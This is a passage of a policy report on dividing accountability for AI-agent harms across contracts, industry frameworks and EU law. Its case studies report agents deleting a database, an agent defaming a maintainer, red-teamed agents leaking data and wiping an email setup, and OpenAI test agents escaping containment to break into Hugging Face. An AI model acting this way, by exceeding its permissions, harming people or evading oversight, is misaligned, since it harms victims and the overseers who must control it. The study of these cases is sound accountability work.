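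The AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports about harm from AI, lists Replit as both developer and deployer. With a single vendor, Lemkin knew where to complain and quickly got an answer. Crane had to work out which company was responsible for each failure, and even then only Railway explained its part. But Replit's wider control had not prevented the deletion. Replit ran both the agent and the database, so it could have enforced the freeze itself, and it separated live data from test data only after the deletion.

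### An agent with no known owner

Unlike Crane and Lemkin, Scott Shambaugh did not know whose agent had done the damage. Shambaugh is a volunteer who helps maintain matplotlib, a free code library for drawing charts. In February 2026 an agent called MJ Rathbun submitted a change to the library, and Shambaugh rejected it because matplotlib requires a human who can show that they understand any new code. *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* (Shambaugh, 2026) reports that the agent then researched Shambaugh online and published a post, based partly on invented details, that accused the volunteer of prejudice, ego and fear of competition.

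The agent ran on OpenClaw, free software for running agents on people's own machines. Shambaugh publicly asked OpenClaw users to check whether the agent was theirs. The Wall Street Journal could not find its creator either, according to Gizmodo's *It's Probably a Bit Much to Say This AI Agent Cyberbullied*. The best evidence was the public record on GitHub, where the agent submitted its code. Shambaugh used it to show that the agent had worked day and night for 59 hours and published the attack eight hours in. This suggested that the agent was running by itself, but it didn't identify the owner.

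The operator eventually came forward anonymously, and Shambaugh relays their account in a later post. The operator had switched between models from several providers, so no single company could see everything the agent was doing. When the agent asked how to answer comments on its code, the operator usually replied with something like "you respond, dont ask me". The operator claimed not to have read the attack before the agent published it, and afterwards told the agent only to be more professional. The agent then kept running for six days.

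Each model provider could have cut off its own model, but would have seen only some of the conversation. GitHub could have closed the account. Only the operator could both see everything and switch the agent off, and the operator chose to do neither for most of a week.

Shambaugh estimates a 75 per cent chance that the agent wrote the attack without direction, a 20 per cent chance that the operator ordered or approved it, and a 5 per cent chance that a person wrote it while posing as an agent. These are one person's estimates, and much of the evidence comes from an anonymous operator with a reason to play down their own part. They matter for judging how badly the operator behaved, but much less for deciding whether the operator was accountable for the post. Even without ordering an attack, someone who starts an agent and then ignores its questions has failed to supervise it.

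The operator apologised, according to The Decoder's *The operator behind the AI agent that defamed an open-source developer*, but only if the experiment had "personally harmed" Shambaugh. An anonymous apology has few consequences for the person who makes it, because nobody can question or penalise them.

When the technology site Ars Technica covered the story, it attributed quotations to Shambaugh that an AI system had made up. Ars Technica admitted the error within days and the reporter apologised under their own name, so readers knew whom to criticise. Shambaugh wants the same to be possible with agents, and proposes that operators be liable for what their agents do and that platforms help trace the owners. Shambaugh argues that the large model providers cannot solve this alone, because people can also run openly available models on their own computers.

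### When everyone is known

Knowing who owns an agent does not always settle who is responsible. In *Agents of Chaos*, Shapira, Wendler and colleagues (2026) set up six OpenClaw agents on separate virtual machines, four using the model Kimi K2.5 and two using Claude Opus 4.6. Each agent had an owner, an email account and a place on a shared chat server, and it could run almost any command on its machine. In February 2026, twenty AI researchers spent two weeks trying to make the agents misbehave. The team knew every participant and kept full chat logs.

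One of them, Natalie, asked an agent called Ash to keep a secret and later to delete the email that contained it. Ash had no tool for deleting emails. After some pressure, it offered to reset its whole email setup instead and asked Natalie to confirm, which she did twice. The reset wiped out a setup that had taken a long time to build, and Ash's owner, Chris, had to reinstall it. Ash reported that the secret was gone, but the email was still in the mailbox on the mail company's website.

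Ash had asked for approval before doing something drastic, as many proposals for overseeing agents recommend. But it asked the person who wanted the email deleted, who had no authority over Chris's account. An approval step can't protect an account's owner if the agent asks someone else.

Other agents gave away information just as easily. In a test using fictional details planted by the researchers, one agent refused a researcher's direct request for a Social Security number, then disclosed it when the researcher asked for the full email. In another case, a researcher who did not own the agent obtained a list of 124 emails and the text of nine of them by claiming to be in a hurry.

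Shapira and colleagues ask who is responsible when an agent has to choose between its owner's interests and someone else's secret, given that the model provider and the owner both shape how it behaves. They say they do not know. They also leave open whether the leaked emails were the fault of the person who asked for them or of whoever built the agent without better safeguards.

The researchers already knew who had typed what, so more evidence would not have helped much. They lacked a prior agreement about who had to check that a request came from someone entitled to make it. Chris could have limited the agent's powers, the software could have distinguished owners from strangers, and the model provider could have trained the model to question requests more often. Natalie, who pressed for the deletion, is the easiest to blame, but a company cannot rely on strangers to protect its email.

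The experiment cannot show how often such failures happen. Shapira and colleagues set out to find vulnerabilities, and one example is enough to show that a vulnerability exists. They also gave the agents far more freedom than a cautious firm would, the software was unreliable, and people started most of the agents' actions.

### One company in every role

The break-in at Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, is a useful test of whether oversight is easier when one company controls the whole runtime than when control is divided. OpenAI had almost every role. It had built the models, configured the agents and given them their tasks, and it ran the computers they worked on and held the logs.

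OpenAI was measuring how well its models could find and exploit weaknesses in software. To measure their full ability, it had switched off some of the safeguards it uses in its products and relied on an isolated environment to contain the agents. The agents escaped and searched for answers to the test, some of which they expected to find at Hugging Face. The dates below come from an OpenAI technical report.

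| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| About 26 May | An internal team at OpenAI sees an agent using an improvised message board, and agents reaching the internet without permission |
| 27 June | A security alert leads staff to the message board. On-call staff advise that the test need not stop |
| 5 July | After another alert, staff find that agents have taken control of an internal service, and shut it down |
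| 7 July | OpenAI resumes its cybersecurity tests after two days of repairs |
| 8 July | Agents reach the internet again |
| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face's systems |
| 16 July | Hugging Face, having detected the intrusion, discloses it publicly |
| 17 July | OpenAI contacts Hugging Face as a customer, to ask whether the intrusion affected OpenAI's data |
| 19 July | An alert about activity on its own systems leads OpenAI to start stopping the tests |
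| 20 July | OpenAI contacts Hugging Face again, and the companies connect their investigations |
| 21 July | OpenAI discloses its part |
| 23–29 July | OpenAI shuts down the family of research models behind most of the activity |

On 17 July, OpenAI asked about an attack without knowing that its own agents had carried it out. Hugging Face had evidence of the break-in, while the evidence of what the agents had been doing was at OpenAI. Three days later, OpenAI's staff found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored with another company. Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of the credentials and said it had come across the name of an OpenAI server in its own investigation.

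The match came a week after the intrusion ended, and only because a separate alert had led OpenAI to look at its own agents. Hugging Face might have waited much longer for a match if the agents had belonged to someone like MJ Rathbun's operator.

### Behaviour or management?

OpenAI attributes the agents' conduct to "a rare and unexpected confluence of events". Some of the test's 898 tasks may have been impossible. There were 198 that no model had ever solved, and these made up 93 per cent of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. OpenAI had also trained the main model to be persistent, and training had sometimes rewarded it for getting around obstacles in ways nobody intended. Once agents found messages from other agents, they began to work together.

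Nguyen, Meyer and colleagues, who wrote a report on the incident for a research centre at Princeton University, reject this emphasis in *Don't Let 'Misaligned' and 'Rogue' Agents Obscure Corporate Accountability* (2026). They regard the incident as a series of ordinary management failures. People at OpenAI set the agents' goals and limits, saw the warnings and let the tests continue. Nguyen and colleagues see no evidence that the agents were beyond control. They fear that investigators who begin with the model's behaviour will end up building OpenAI's defence for it. The concern is pressing because federal and state officials have opened inquiries.

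They count 64 days from OpenAI's first observation to the shutdown of the last model. That is a little unfair to OpenAI, because it includes more than a week after the company had begun to contain the problem. The 46 days between the first observation and the break-in are a better measure of how long OpenAI had to prevent it.

OpenAI responded to the warnings in early July by rebuilding the service, blocking the routes it knew about and reporting a flaw to the software's maker. The agents then got out through a different flaw that nobody had known about. This makes the decision to resume on 7 July easier to understand, but does not justify it. OpenAI's staff had just learned that the agents would break into an internal service to pursue their goals, and repairing that service gave little reason to think they would stop trying.

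The model's training may well explain why the agents looked for a way out, but not why the tests continued. By 27 June the on-call staff knew about the message board. According to OpenAI, the leaders responsible for incident response still did not appreciate its existence or significance in early July. OpenAI had the logs, the alerts and the power to stop everything, but the people who saw the warnings did not get them to the people who could have weighed them together. The retailer's support clerk and engineer had the same difficulty.

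OpenAI's remedies partly support the Princeton view. It plans to define which warnings staff must escalate and who may halt a test. It now expects staff to pause an activity if they cannot establish within 30 minutes that a severe alert is false. OpenAI also says that its new monitoring of models' reasoning would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in. That alert would have been valuable, but the June alert came two weeks before the break-in and did not stop the test.

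Most of the public evidence about the incident comes from OpenAI. METR, which evaluates AI models, examined the agents' behaviour with the research group Redwood Research, but Nguyen and colleagues point out that METR's report did not cover how well the safeguards worked or how well OpenAI investigated. They also write that outsiders have since disclosed at least a dozen other security incidents involving OpenAI.

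Public cases are a skewed sample. Lemkin and Crane could draw attention to their losses on social media, and Shambaugh had the time and technical knowledge to investigate, which most targets would lack. Nobody can tell from such cases how often agents fail, or whether divided control makes failure more likely. Quiet mistakes, such as the retailer's late refunds, are probably the most under-reported.

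## How do contracts and industry frameworks divide the duty?

Companies usually divide responsibility for an agent before anything goes wrong, in contracts that one company writes and the other accepts. The retailer accepted its model provider's standard terms when it opened an account, and probably nobody in its finance department has read them. Those terms largely determine who had to check the agent's work and how much of the $60,000 in late refunds the retailer can recover.

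### Who has to watch the agent

If the retailer rents its model under Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service*, as they stood in November 2026, it must follow Anthropic's usage policy and answer reasonable requests for information about how it uses the model. Anthropic can suspend the account if it reasonably believes that the retailer has broken the policy, or if serving the retailer would become materially more expensive. Anthropic owes nothing for losses that a suspension causes. The contract therefore lets Anthropic stop the agent but doesn't require Anthropic to monitor it.

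The terms assign that duty to the retailer. They state that "Customer is responsible for all activity under its account", and they require the customer to judge whether the model's outputs suit its purpose, "including where human review is appropriate". The retailer therefore decides whether a $40 refund needs a person's approval.

OpenAI's *Service terms* (2026), updated on 13 November, place an express oversight duty on users of its "dots", agents that can act and spend money for a user. The user, who may be a single person, must provide "oversight appropriate to the task and its potential consequences", which includes setting limits and reviewing what the agent does and writes. ConductAtlas, a website that tracks changes to companies' terms, recorded these responsibilities as new on 30 September 2026.

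Anysphere makes Cursor, the coding agent that deleted PocketOS's database. Users can let Cursor run code without confirming each step. Under Anysphere's *Terms of Service*, as they stood in early September 2026, users who do this accept all the risks, including data loss, and must ensure that "appropriate safeguards, testing, and monitoring" are in place. (Firms that have signed Anysphere's *Master Services Agreement* come under that contract instead.)

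Tool hosts have begun to write similar clauses. Vercel hosts websites and applications, and some of its services use AI to act on a customer's account. Vercel's *Updates to Legal Terms* (June 2026) makes customers responsible for any outside agent they connect and for what Vercel's own AI does for them. Vercel provides activity logs, and customers control the AI's scope through their settings. One of the published questions is who decides whether an action was within that scope. Vercel replies that customers should review their settings, but it doesn't say who decides.

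### What the retailer could recover

A *warranty* is a promise about the quality of a product. Anthropic supplies its services "as is" and does not promise that outputs will be accurate or free of errors. The May 2025 version of OpenAI's business agreement, since replaced, promised that the services would match their documentation in all material respects. The retailer could rely on such a promise only if the documentation guaranteed that the model would apply a 90-day limit correctly every time, which a sensible provider would not guarantee.

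An *indemnity* is a promise to cover the other party when an outsider makes a claim against it. Anthropic will defend a paying customer against claims that the service or its outputs infringe someone's intellectual property, and will pay any resulting award. It does not offer this protection if the retailer's agent emails a customer's address to a stranger.

The retailer gives Anthropic an indemnity in return, which covers claims related to data that the retailer supplied. If the customer whose address leaked sued Anthropic, the retailer might well have to pay for Anthropic's defence, because its own program had sent the address to the model. (It would not have to do so to the extent that the claim arose from Anthropic's own breach of the contract or of the law.)

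OpenAI's indemnity for business customers covers only intellectual property claims, and it excludes customers who "disabled, ignored, or did not use" its relevant safety features. A vendor of hosted agents could usefully apply a similar condition to mistaken payments, covering them as long as the customer left the approval gate on. This would give the customer a financial reason to use the gate and the vendor a financial reason to make it work well.

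A *liability cap* limits what one party can recover from the other. Anthropic's terms limit each side's liability to the fees the customer paid in the previous 12 months, and exclude lost profits and lost data. The cap does not apply to the indemnities. Anysphere's limit is six months' fees or $100, whichever is greater. According to ConductAtlas' *OpenAI Business Terms*, OpenAI's business customers can recover at most 12 months' fees.

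If the retailer spends $500 a month on model calls, a cap of 12 months' fees comes to $6,000, a tenth of its loss. To recover anything, the retailer would have to show that the provider broke one of the few promises it made.

The retailer would also struggle to investigate. The main text of Anthropic's terms gives customers no right to audit the company or inspect its logs, although Anthropic can require information from customers. OpenAI's 2025 agreement let customers request a copy of an independent auditor's report once a year, but that report covered security controls and would not show why a model had approved a refund for a five-month-old kettle.

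Duties to report problems are similarly uneven. Anthropic's customers must promptly tell it if they believe someone has compromised their account, but in its main terms Anthropic does not promise to tell customers when a model starts making a new kind of mistake. Under its 2025 agreement, OpenAI had to notify customers of an update that materially reduced what a service could do, and they could then end the contract. An update that made a model slightly more likely to get dates wrong would probably not have required notice.

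### An agent's acts as the user's own

The terms of many coding tools follow the same pattern. *Accountable Agents in Software Engineering* (Treude, 2026) examined 14 documents available on 12 February 2026, including general terms of service, usage policies and licences. They covered nine products, including Cursor, GitHub Copilot, Replit and the services of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google.

Two researchers independently read the documents and sorted the clauses under four headings: ownership of inputs and outputs, responsibility and liability, use of data, and automated or delegated use. They discussed ambiguous clauses until they agreed. For example, they put one OpenAI passage under two headings because it gives users ownership of the output and also tells them to check it.

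Providers consistently gave users rights in what the tool produced and made them responsible for whether it was correct and lawful. They differed more over indemnities, liability caps and the reuse of data. Treude concludes that the terms treat an agent's behaviour as "an extension of user intent", however much the agent did on its own, so handing a task to an agent has the same contractual effect as using a tool.

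Treude thinks this made sense when a programmer looked at each suggestion before accepting it. It makes less sense when an agent carries out a long series of steps, because the user may have approved the goal without seeing any of them. The deletion of PocketOS's live database was an extension of what the company wanted only in a very loose sense.

The sample is limited because it mixes business and consumer documents, and its only AWS document is a 2023 service level agreement. Treude calls the findings preliminary and does not count how many documents contain each clause. OpenAI's newer clause on oversight suggests that companies are starting to write about delegation separately, but so far they have spelled out the user's duty without sharing it.

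Treude suggests dividing responsibility by stage, with separate records of who started an action, approved the plan, carried it out and put the result into use. For the refund agent, such a record might show that an engineer changed the instructions and put them into use without anyone approving them. The directors could start their inquiry there, but the record would not oblige the model provider to answer them.

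Users may not know about the duties they have accepted. Treude found that product screens and developer documentation rarely mention them, so many developers see the terms only when they open an account. A team leader at the retailer could breach a duty to review the agent's work without knowing that the firm had one.

### CoSAI's five layers

Industry groups have tried to divide the work more finely than a sales contract does. In an early attempt at OpenAI in 2023, Shavit and colleagues wanted developers, deployers and users to agree on basic good practice for each role, so that after an accident people could see who had departed from it. They expected the division of responsibility to vary with the setting. The doctor might bear more of it when a hospital uses a diagnostic agent, while the company might bear more when it sells the same agent to the public. They did not yet have firm recommendations.

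The Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI), an industry project, goes into much more detail in its *AI Shared Responsibility Framework, V1.0* (2026), which was approved on 26 May and extends the cloud industry's shared responsibility model to AI. Its main principle is "exactly one accountable party per activity", though other parties may do the work or support it. Contributors included Cisco, Intel, Meta, Anthropic and IBM, according to CoSAI (2026), but the framework does not necessarily represent every member's views.

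CoSAI divides an AI system into five layers, which fit the firm-run refund agent as follows:

| Layer | What it covers | In the refund example |
|---|---|---|
| Business and usage | Business rules, legal compliance, staff training | The retailer sets the 90-day limit and decides when a person must step in |
| Information | What data the agent can use and keep | The retailer decides what the agent may remember, and its engineers restrict the memory to match |
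| Application | The program around the model, its tools and its safety checks | The retailer's engineers check each refund request and build a way to stop the agent |
| Platform | The service that runs the model | The model provider, or a cloud company such as AWS, secures the service and supplies access and log controls |
| Model provider | The model's training, testing and documentation | The model provider publishes new versions and known weaknesses |

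After a failure, CoSAI wants companies to ask which layer's controls failed and who has to fix them. The late refunds were mostly a failure of the application layer, where the retailer's program had no date check. The supervisor's favour also suggests a failure in the information layer, where nobody had decided what the agent should be allowed to remember.

CoSAI gives a similar example of an agent that negotiates contracts with a financial firm's suppliers. One company provides the software that coordinates the agent's steps, a developer builds the limits on what the agent can agree to, and the firm sets the business rules and decides when to involve a person. If the agent accepts terms it had no authority to accept, the firm should already know whose failure that was.

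None of the framework's eight roles fits the payment company, which carries out requests from someone else's agent. CoSAI reasonably makes the application developer accountable for connections to outside tools, but it gives tool hosts no task of their own, even though the tool host is one of the most effective places to stop an agent. Railway, for example, could have saved PocketOS's database by delaying the deletion.

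### When the agent works alone

CoSAI also divides accountability according to how independent the agent is, on a scale from 0 to 5. At levels 0 and 1, a person starts every action, so the user or the user's organisation is accountable. At levels 2 and 3, where a person approves the agent's plans or actively monitors it, accountability shifts to the application developer. At levels 4 and 5, people only handle exceptions or review the results afterwards, and the company that supplies the agent platform shares accountability with the developer.

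The refund agent probably belongs at level 4, because it issues refunds by itself and nobody watches them live. In the firm-run version, the retailer wrote both the loop and the application, so it would hold both shares of the accountability. In the vendor-hosted version, the vendor would also be accountable for the agent's behaviour.

Sharing accountability is hard to reconcile with CoSAI's own principle of one accountable party per activity. The principle does not hold at the levels where it would be most useful, since a retailer and a vendor who share accountability can each wait for the other to act. Shared accountability is also hard to reconcile with the contracts. OpenAI makes users responsible for what their agents do, however independently the agents work.

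CoSAI's guidance is more useful on what evidence companies should be able to show. For agents at levels 4 and 5, it asks for complete action logs and a test of the off switch every month or after each new deployment. At the retailer, a realistic test would start with the support clerk who spots a late refund. If the clerk did not know whom to call, the retailer would learn this in an afternoon rather than after losing a month's refunds.

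An example table in the framework gives people up to a minute to pause an agent that has broken a policy, and up to ten seconds to halt one that has caused a safety violation. Most firms would find these targets hard to meet, but even a ten-second response could have been too slow for PocketOS's agent, which deleted the database in nine seconds.

CoSAI compares its framework with simpler ones that have three layers, roughly usage, application and platform. One is a 2023 proposal published by the Cloud Security Alliance. According to CoSAI, the simpler models have only two roles, provider and customer, and leave it unclear who must comply with industry-specific regulations. They also do not cover training data, the limits of agents or employees' use of unapproved AI tools.

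This comparison is CoSAI's own, so it naturally favours CoSAI's larger model. Two roles may be enough for a retailer that runs its own loop and buys only model calls. They work badly when the retailer buys from an agent vendor, because the vendor is both a provider to the retailer and a customer of the model provider. The two groups are hardly rivals, and CoSAI cites the Alliance's January 2026 work on levels of autonomy among the sources for its own.

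Neither division is binding by itself. CoSAI leaves penalties, compensation and repairs to law, contracts and company policy, and tells organisations to make sure their contracts cover them. So a retailer can adopt all five layers and still have a provider that commits to almost nothing in its terms.

### Does the loss fall on the right party?

There is a good case for leaving much of this to contracts, because a legislature cannot know that a particular retailer refunds kettles for 90 days, or that its finance department reviews October's total on 5 November. The retailer and its provider could agree to keep the logs for 60 days and to give a week's notice of any change to the model.

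They could also put a price on the risk. Suppose there is a 5 per cent chance each year of a month like the one that cost the retailer $60,000. That averages $3,000 a year, so a provider that agreed to cover the loss would have to charge at least that much extra, raising the retailer's $6,000 bill for model calls by at least half. The retailer could instead have an engineer add a date check in a few hours. For this kind of mistake, standard terms leave the loss with the party that can prevent it most cheaply.

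Providers defend their terms on the ground that they know too little about how each customer uses their services. Vercel says it is "unable to determine which actions were or weren't within your knowledge" after an outside tool has run up a bill. Shavit and colleagues also expected that the deployer would often know more about the particular use than the model's developer. For example, a model provider with thousands of customers can't be expected to learn each one's refund policy.

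This reply is persuasive about the 90-day rule but much less so about the model. The provider knows when it has changed the model, but the retailer may not. If an update caused the same loss at 1,000 similar retailers, they would together lose $60 million and could recover at most $6 million, even if they all proved the provider was at fault. Only the provider could correct the model, but it would bear at most a tenth of the loss. The reply is also weaker when a company builds the agent itself, as Vercel does for some of its services, because the company then chooses both how the agent behaves and who pays for its mistakes.

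The largest customers may be able to negotiate a better balance, but a small retailer usually can't. Anthropic can change its commercial terms with 30 days' notice, and Anysphere can change its terms immediately by posting the new ones. The EU's AI Act requires some suppliers to put their cooperation in writing, but the customer may still have no chance to change what the agreement says.

Vendors can also pass their suppliers' terms on to customers. DataRobot's *AI Policy* (2026) applies the model providers' conditions to customers of DataRobot's AI platform, as if those customers had bought from the providers directly. A firm that buys an agent from one company may thus accept duties written by several others, with little chance to discuss them with any of those companies.

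A contract can also give someone a task without the means to do it. The standard terms cover duties much more thoroughly than the access needed to perform them. Anysphere's terms require monitoring of code that runs automatically, but that monitoring would not have saved PocketOS's database. A retailer whose vendor hosts the agent can review only the records that the vendor shares. The remedy is to include the necessary access with each task. For example, a clause requiring the retailer to review refunds would also entitle it to the relevant logs and to a control that stops payments.

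A contract gives the least protection to people outside it. The customer whose address the agent leaked never agreed to a liability cap and can try to sue any of the companies, as Capital One's customers sued Amazon. If the claim against the model provider succeeds, the indemnity may require the retailer to cover the cost. The customer is still paid, but the provider has less reason to prevent the next leak. If the provider has a good defence and the retailer has no money, the customer may get nothing.

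Insurance could cover some of these losses, but insurers have started to limit their exposure to AI. In January 2026 Verisk, which drafts standard policy wording for American insurers, introduced optional clauses that exclude generative AI from general liability policies. These policies cover claims by other people, so they would not normally have covered the late refunds even without an exclusion. But if the agent defamed a customer and the retailer's policy contained one of these exclusions, the retailer might have to pay the whole claim itself.

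## What does European Union law require of each party?

If the retailer also sells kettles in France, European Union law applies to its refund agent regardless of its contracts. The EU's AI Act, in force since August 2024, covers companies based elsewhere when people in the EU use the output of their AI systems. It creates something close to an explicit oversight duty, but only for systems it classes as high-risk, which probably don't include the refund agent.

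The Act requires little for the refund agent as it stands. Customers must be able to tell that they are dealing with AI, and the retailer must help its staff understand the technology. Under *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), which amended the Act in July, firms need not guarantee "any specific level" of understanding. Meeting both duties would not stop the agent from paying late refunds.

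### Which agents count as high-risk

Some AI systems are high-risk because they are regulated products, such as certain medical devices, or safety components of such products. Others are high-risk because their provider intends them for listed uses in eight areas, including recruitment, education, credit and the courts. This second category depends on a system's purpose, not on how independently it acts. The coding agent that deleted PocketOS's database would probably fall outside it, because writing software is not a listed use.

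If the retailer also used its agent to decide which customers may pay for a cooker in instalments, the agent would become high-risk, because judging people's creditworthiness is a listed use. This would be true even if its model, tools and credentials stayed the same.

Many agents are harder to classify because their makers sell them for almost any use. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) cites a study in which experts could not conclusively classify nearly 40 per cent of 106 uses of AI. Under draft guidelines that the European Commission published in May 2026, a general-purpose system would count as high-risk unless its provider consistently rules out high-risk uses in its instructions, contracts and terms. A vendor that advertised an agent for any office task could not avoid that classification with a single disclaimer in its terms.

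None of the duties for high-risk systems applies yet. The 2026 amendments postponed them to 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as credit and to 2 August 2028 for regulated products, partly because technical standards were late. The amendments did not postpone the chapter with the duties to monitor systems on the market and report serious incidents, but those duties cover only high-risk systems, and the rules that define such systems start on the later dates.

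An instalment agent that goes into use before 2 December 2027 will stay outside the rules until its design changes significantly. The amendments do not settle whether replacing the model behind an agent is a significant change. This matters because a provider may replace a model several times a year, and the retailer may have no say in it.

### Provider, deployer or both

The *provider* of an AI system develops it, or has someone else develop it, and sells it or puts it into use under its own name. The *deployer* uses the system under its own authority. A retailer that builds and runs its own agent is both. If it buys a hosted agent instead, the vendor is the provider and the retailer is the deployer.

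The company that develops a general-purpose model and puts it on the market has separate duties as the model's provider. It must document the model's abilities and limits for firms that build on it. If the model is among the most capable, the company must also assess and reduce large-scale risks and report serious incidents. It does not have to monitor individual customers' agents.

Under Article 25 of the AI Act, a deployer becomes a provider if it puts its own name on a high-risk system, substantially modifies one, or changes another system's purpose so that the system becomes high-risk. A retailer that bought a hosted support agent and used it to make credit decisions would take on the provider's duties, even though the vendor still ran the agent.

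Under the amended article, the vendor would then have to supply technical documents, disclose known limitations and failure modes, and give the retailer targeted access for testing. These duties do not apply if the vendor had clearly specified that customers must not turn its system into a high-risk one. A retailer that missed or ignored that warning would have a provider's duties but no right to the information it needed to perform them. This exception is fair to the vendor but does little for the retailer's customers who apply for credit.

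People who use AI for personal, non-professional activities are not deployers. If MJ Rathbun's operator ran the agent as a hobby in Europe, the Act would not require them to read its questions, let alone answer them properly. (A company running the same agent would not have a high-risk deployer's duties either, since submitting code and writing blog posts are not listed uses.)

### What the high-risk rules demand

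The table below divides the main duties for a high-risk agent between the parties. A retailer that builds and runs its own instalment agent has to perform the duties in both columns.

| Task | Provider of the system | Deployer |
|---|---|---|
| Logging | Build in automatic logs (Article 12) and keep those under its control (Article 19) | Keep the logs under its control (Article 26) |
| Human oversight | Design the system so that people can understand, override and stop it (Article 14) | Assign people with the competence, training and authority to oversee it (Article 26) |
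| Monitoring | Collect and analyse data on how the system performs in use (Article 72) | Monitor it according to the provider's instructions, and suspend use if it presents a serious enough risk (Article 26) |
| Serious incidents | Investigate and report to the authorities, normally within 15 days (Article 73) | Inform the provider immediately, then the authorities (Article 26) |
| Suppliers | Agree in writing on the information, access and help it needs (Article 25) | No equivalent duty |

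The requirement that overseers have authority is the most useful one for the retailer. A support clerk who notices bad decisions but is not allowed to intervene could not be the agent's only overseer. The retailer would have to give the clerk that authority or assign someone else who had it.

A serious incident is one that leads to death, serious harm to health, property or the environment, serious disruption of critical infrastructure, or a breach of laws protecting fundamental rights. If an instalment agent turned people down because of their ethnicity, that would probably count, but if it was too generous for a month, that probably would not, and the retailer would not have to tell anyone outside the company.

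The written agreement with suppliers goes further than most standard terms. It covers companies that supply models, tools, services or components for a high-risk system, but exempts free and open-source suppliers of anything except general-purpose models. In July the European Union added AI models to the list and made breaches punishable by fines of up to €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, or whichever is lower for small and mid-sized firms. Only the system's provider has a right to this agreement, so a retailer that merely deploys a vendor's agent cannot use that right to demand anything from the company behind the model.

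### Logs under whose control?

The European Commission's *Article 12* requires a high-risk system to "technically allow for the automatic recording of events". The records should help people recognise risks and monitor the system. Article 19, reproduced by activemind.legal, separately requires providers to keep these logs for at least six months "to the extent such logs are under their control". Article 26 places the same limit on deployers' duty to keep logs.

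The limit has an obvious justification, because a company can't keep a record that it does not have. But it also means that the duty depends on how the companies have divided the runtime. Suppose the instalment agent offers a payment plan to a customer who plainly cannot afford it, and an investigator wants to know why:

| Record | Who holds it | Does the AI Act require anyone to keep it? |
|---|---|---|
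| Steps of an agent that the retailer runs | Retailer | Yes, the retailer |
| Steps of an agent that a vendor hosts | Vendor, with a view for the retailer | Yes, the vendor; the retailer too, if its access amounts to control |
| Model provider's own copy of the model calls | Model provider, if it logs them | No, unless it also provides or deploys the agent |
| Reasoning that the model provider does not show the retailer | Model provider, if it stores it | No, unless it also provides or deploys the agent |
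| Payment record | Payment company | No, though other laws may |
| Log on the computer of a private user | User | No |

In the firm-run version, the retailer's log would contain the customer's application, the data the agent looked up and the plan it offered. The model provider could delete its copy after 30 days, or never store one. If the reason for the offer appeared only in reasoning that the model provider had withheld, no party would have been required to keep it.

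The clearest gap is that the Act can require a program to produce logs that nobody has to keep. This can happen when a company sells a program for private users to run at home, because the company may have no control over the logs on their machines and the users do not count as deployers.

The Act does not define control over a log, so it is unclear who controls the log of a vendor-hosted agent when the vendor stores the sessions but the retailer can read and delete them through a console. A cautious retailer would export a copy, because each company might otherwise assume that the other is keeping the records when neither is.

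Article 12 gives providers a reason not to minimise the records they control, because it requires them to design a system whose logs make it traceable to a degree that suits its purpose. A provider that puts every important record beyond its own reach has arguably broken Article 12, even if it has no logs to keep under Article 19. It can also use the written agreement to secure logs from its suppliers. These protections work best when the provider has some bargaining power, and they do not cover an ordinary refund agent, whose logs the Act does not require.

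Where the minimum does apply, it would make a practical difference, because a six-month log would outlast the finance department's monthly review.

### Responsible for data it never saw

EU data protection law treats limited access differently. A company that decides why and how to process personal data is a *controller* and is accountable for that processing. A *processor* handles the data on the controller's behalf. Two companies that make these decisions together are joint controllers, a category that the Court of Justice, the EU's highest court, has interpreted broadly.

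In *Wirtschaftsakademie* (2018), a German training company ran a page on Facebook. Facebook placed cookies on visitors' devices and gave the company anonymous statistics about them. The company never saw the underlying data, but the court held that it was a joint controller. By creating the page and choosing criteria for the statistics, it had helped determine what data Facebook collected and why. The court added that joint controllers need not be equally responsible.

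In *Fashion ID* (2019), an online clothing shop put Facebook's "Like" button on its website, and the button sent visitors' data to Facebook whether or not they clicked it. The court held the shop jointly responsible for collecting and transmitting the data, but not for what Facebook did with them afterwards. The shop was responsible only for the operations whose purposes and means it had helped to determine.

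The retailer is in a similar position when its agent sends a customer's name and address to a hosted model. It chose to send them, so being unable to see inside the model provider's systems does not relieve it of responsibility. If the model provider handles the text only on the retailer's instructions, it is a processor, and the retailer must choose one that offers sufficient guarantees. If the model provider also keeps the text for its own purposes, it may be a controller for that storage. Under *Fashion ID*, the retailer would not automatically be responsible for those further uses.

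This is nearly the reverse of the AI Act's rule on logs, under which a party need not keep a record it doesn't control. Under data protection law, a party that sets the processing in motion can be responsible for data it has never been able to see. That gives the retailer a better reason than the Act does to ask its suppliers, before connecting them, what they do.

It also gives outsiders a stronger claim. If the agent emails a customer's address to a stranger, the customer can seek full compensation from any controller or processor that was involved in the processing and bears some responsibility for the harm. The customer does not have to work out each company's share first. The company that pays can then recover the others' shares from them.

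The approach has limits when applied to agents. It covers only personal data, and an agent can issue too large a refund without harming anyone's privacy. It also works best when a court can separate one operation from the next. The Like button transmitted data at an identifiable moment, but the causes of a late refund can be much harder to separate.

Reed and colleagues suggest a broader version. They would allocate responsibility according to each party's contribution, knowledge, control and capacity to prevent harm, and leave the firm that uses the AI with the primary responsibility. This describes the retailer's situation more accurately than a single label does. But someone has to apply the four tests, and after a dispute begins each company has an incentive to understate what it knew. (Microsoft funded the research, and has an interest in how the law treats suppliers like itself.)

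### When defective software causes damage

The EU's revised Product Liability Directive applies to products that companies put on the market after 9 December 2026. It expressly covers software, including software used over the internet. A person who suffers damage from a defective product can claim compensation from its manufacturer without proving that the manufacturer was careless.

Suppose a woman buys a coding agent to tidy her laptop, and it deletes ten years of family photographs. The company that sold the program is the manufacturer. The model the program calls may count as a component. In that case, the model's maker could also be liable if the model was defective, the manufacturer had connected it to the program, and it made the whole product defective. If both companies are liable, the woman can claim all her compensation from either one. Neither company can use a liability cap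 in its terms against her.

Under the old rules, liability depended mainly on a product's condition when it left the manufacturer. The new rules also cover the control that software makers keep afterwards, for instance through updates. A manufacturer can no longer defend itself by showing that a defect appeared later if the defect came from an update within its control or from its failure to supply an update that safety required. This fits hosted agents well, since the loop and the model can both change without any action by the customer.

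Proof is the hard part for a claimant who has never seen the program's logs. If she presents enough facts to make her claim plausible, a court can order the company to disclose relevant evidence that it has. Several presumptions also help her:

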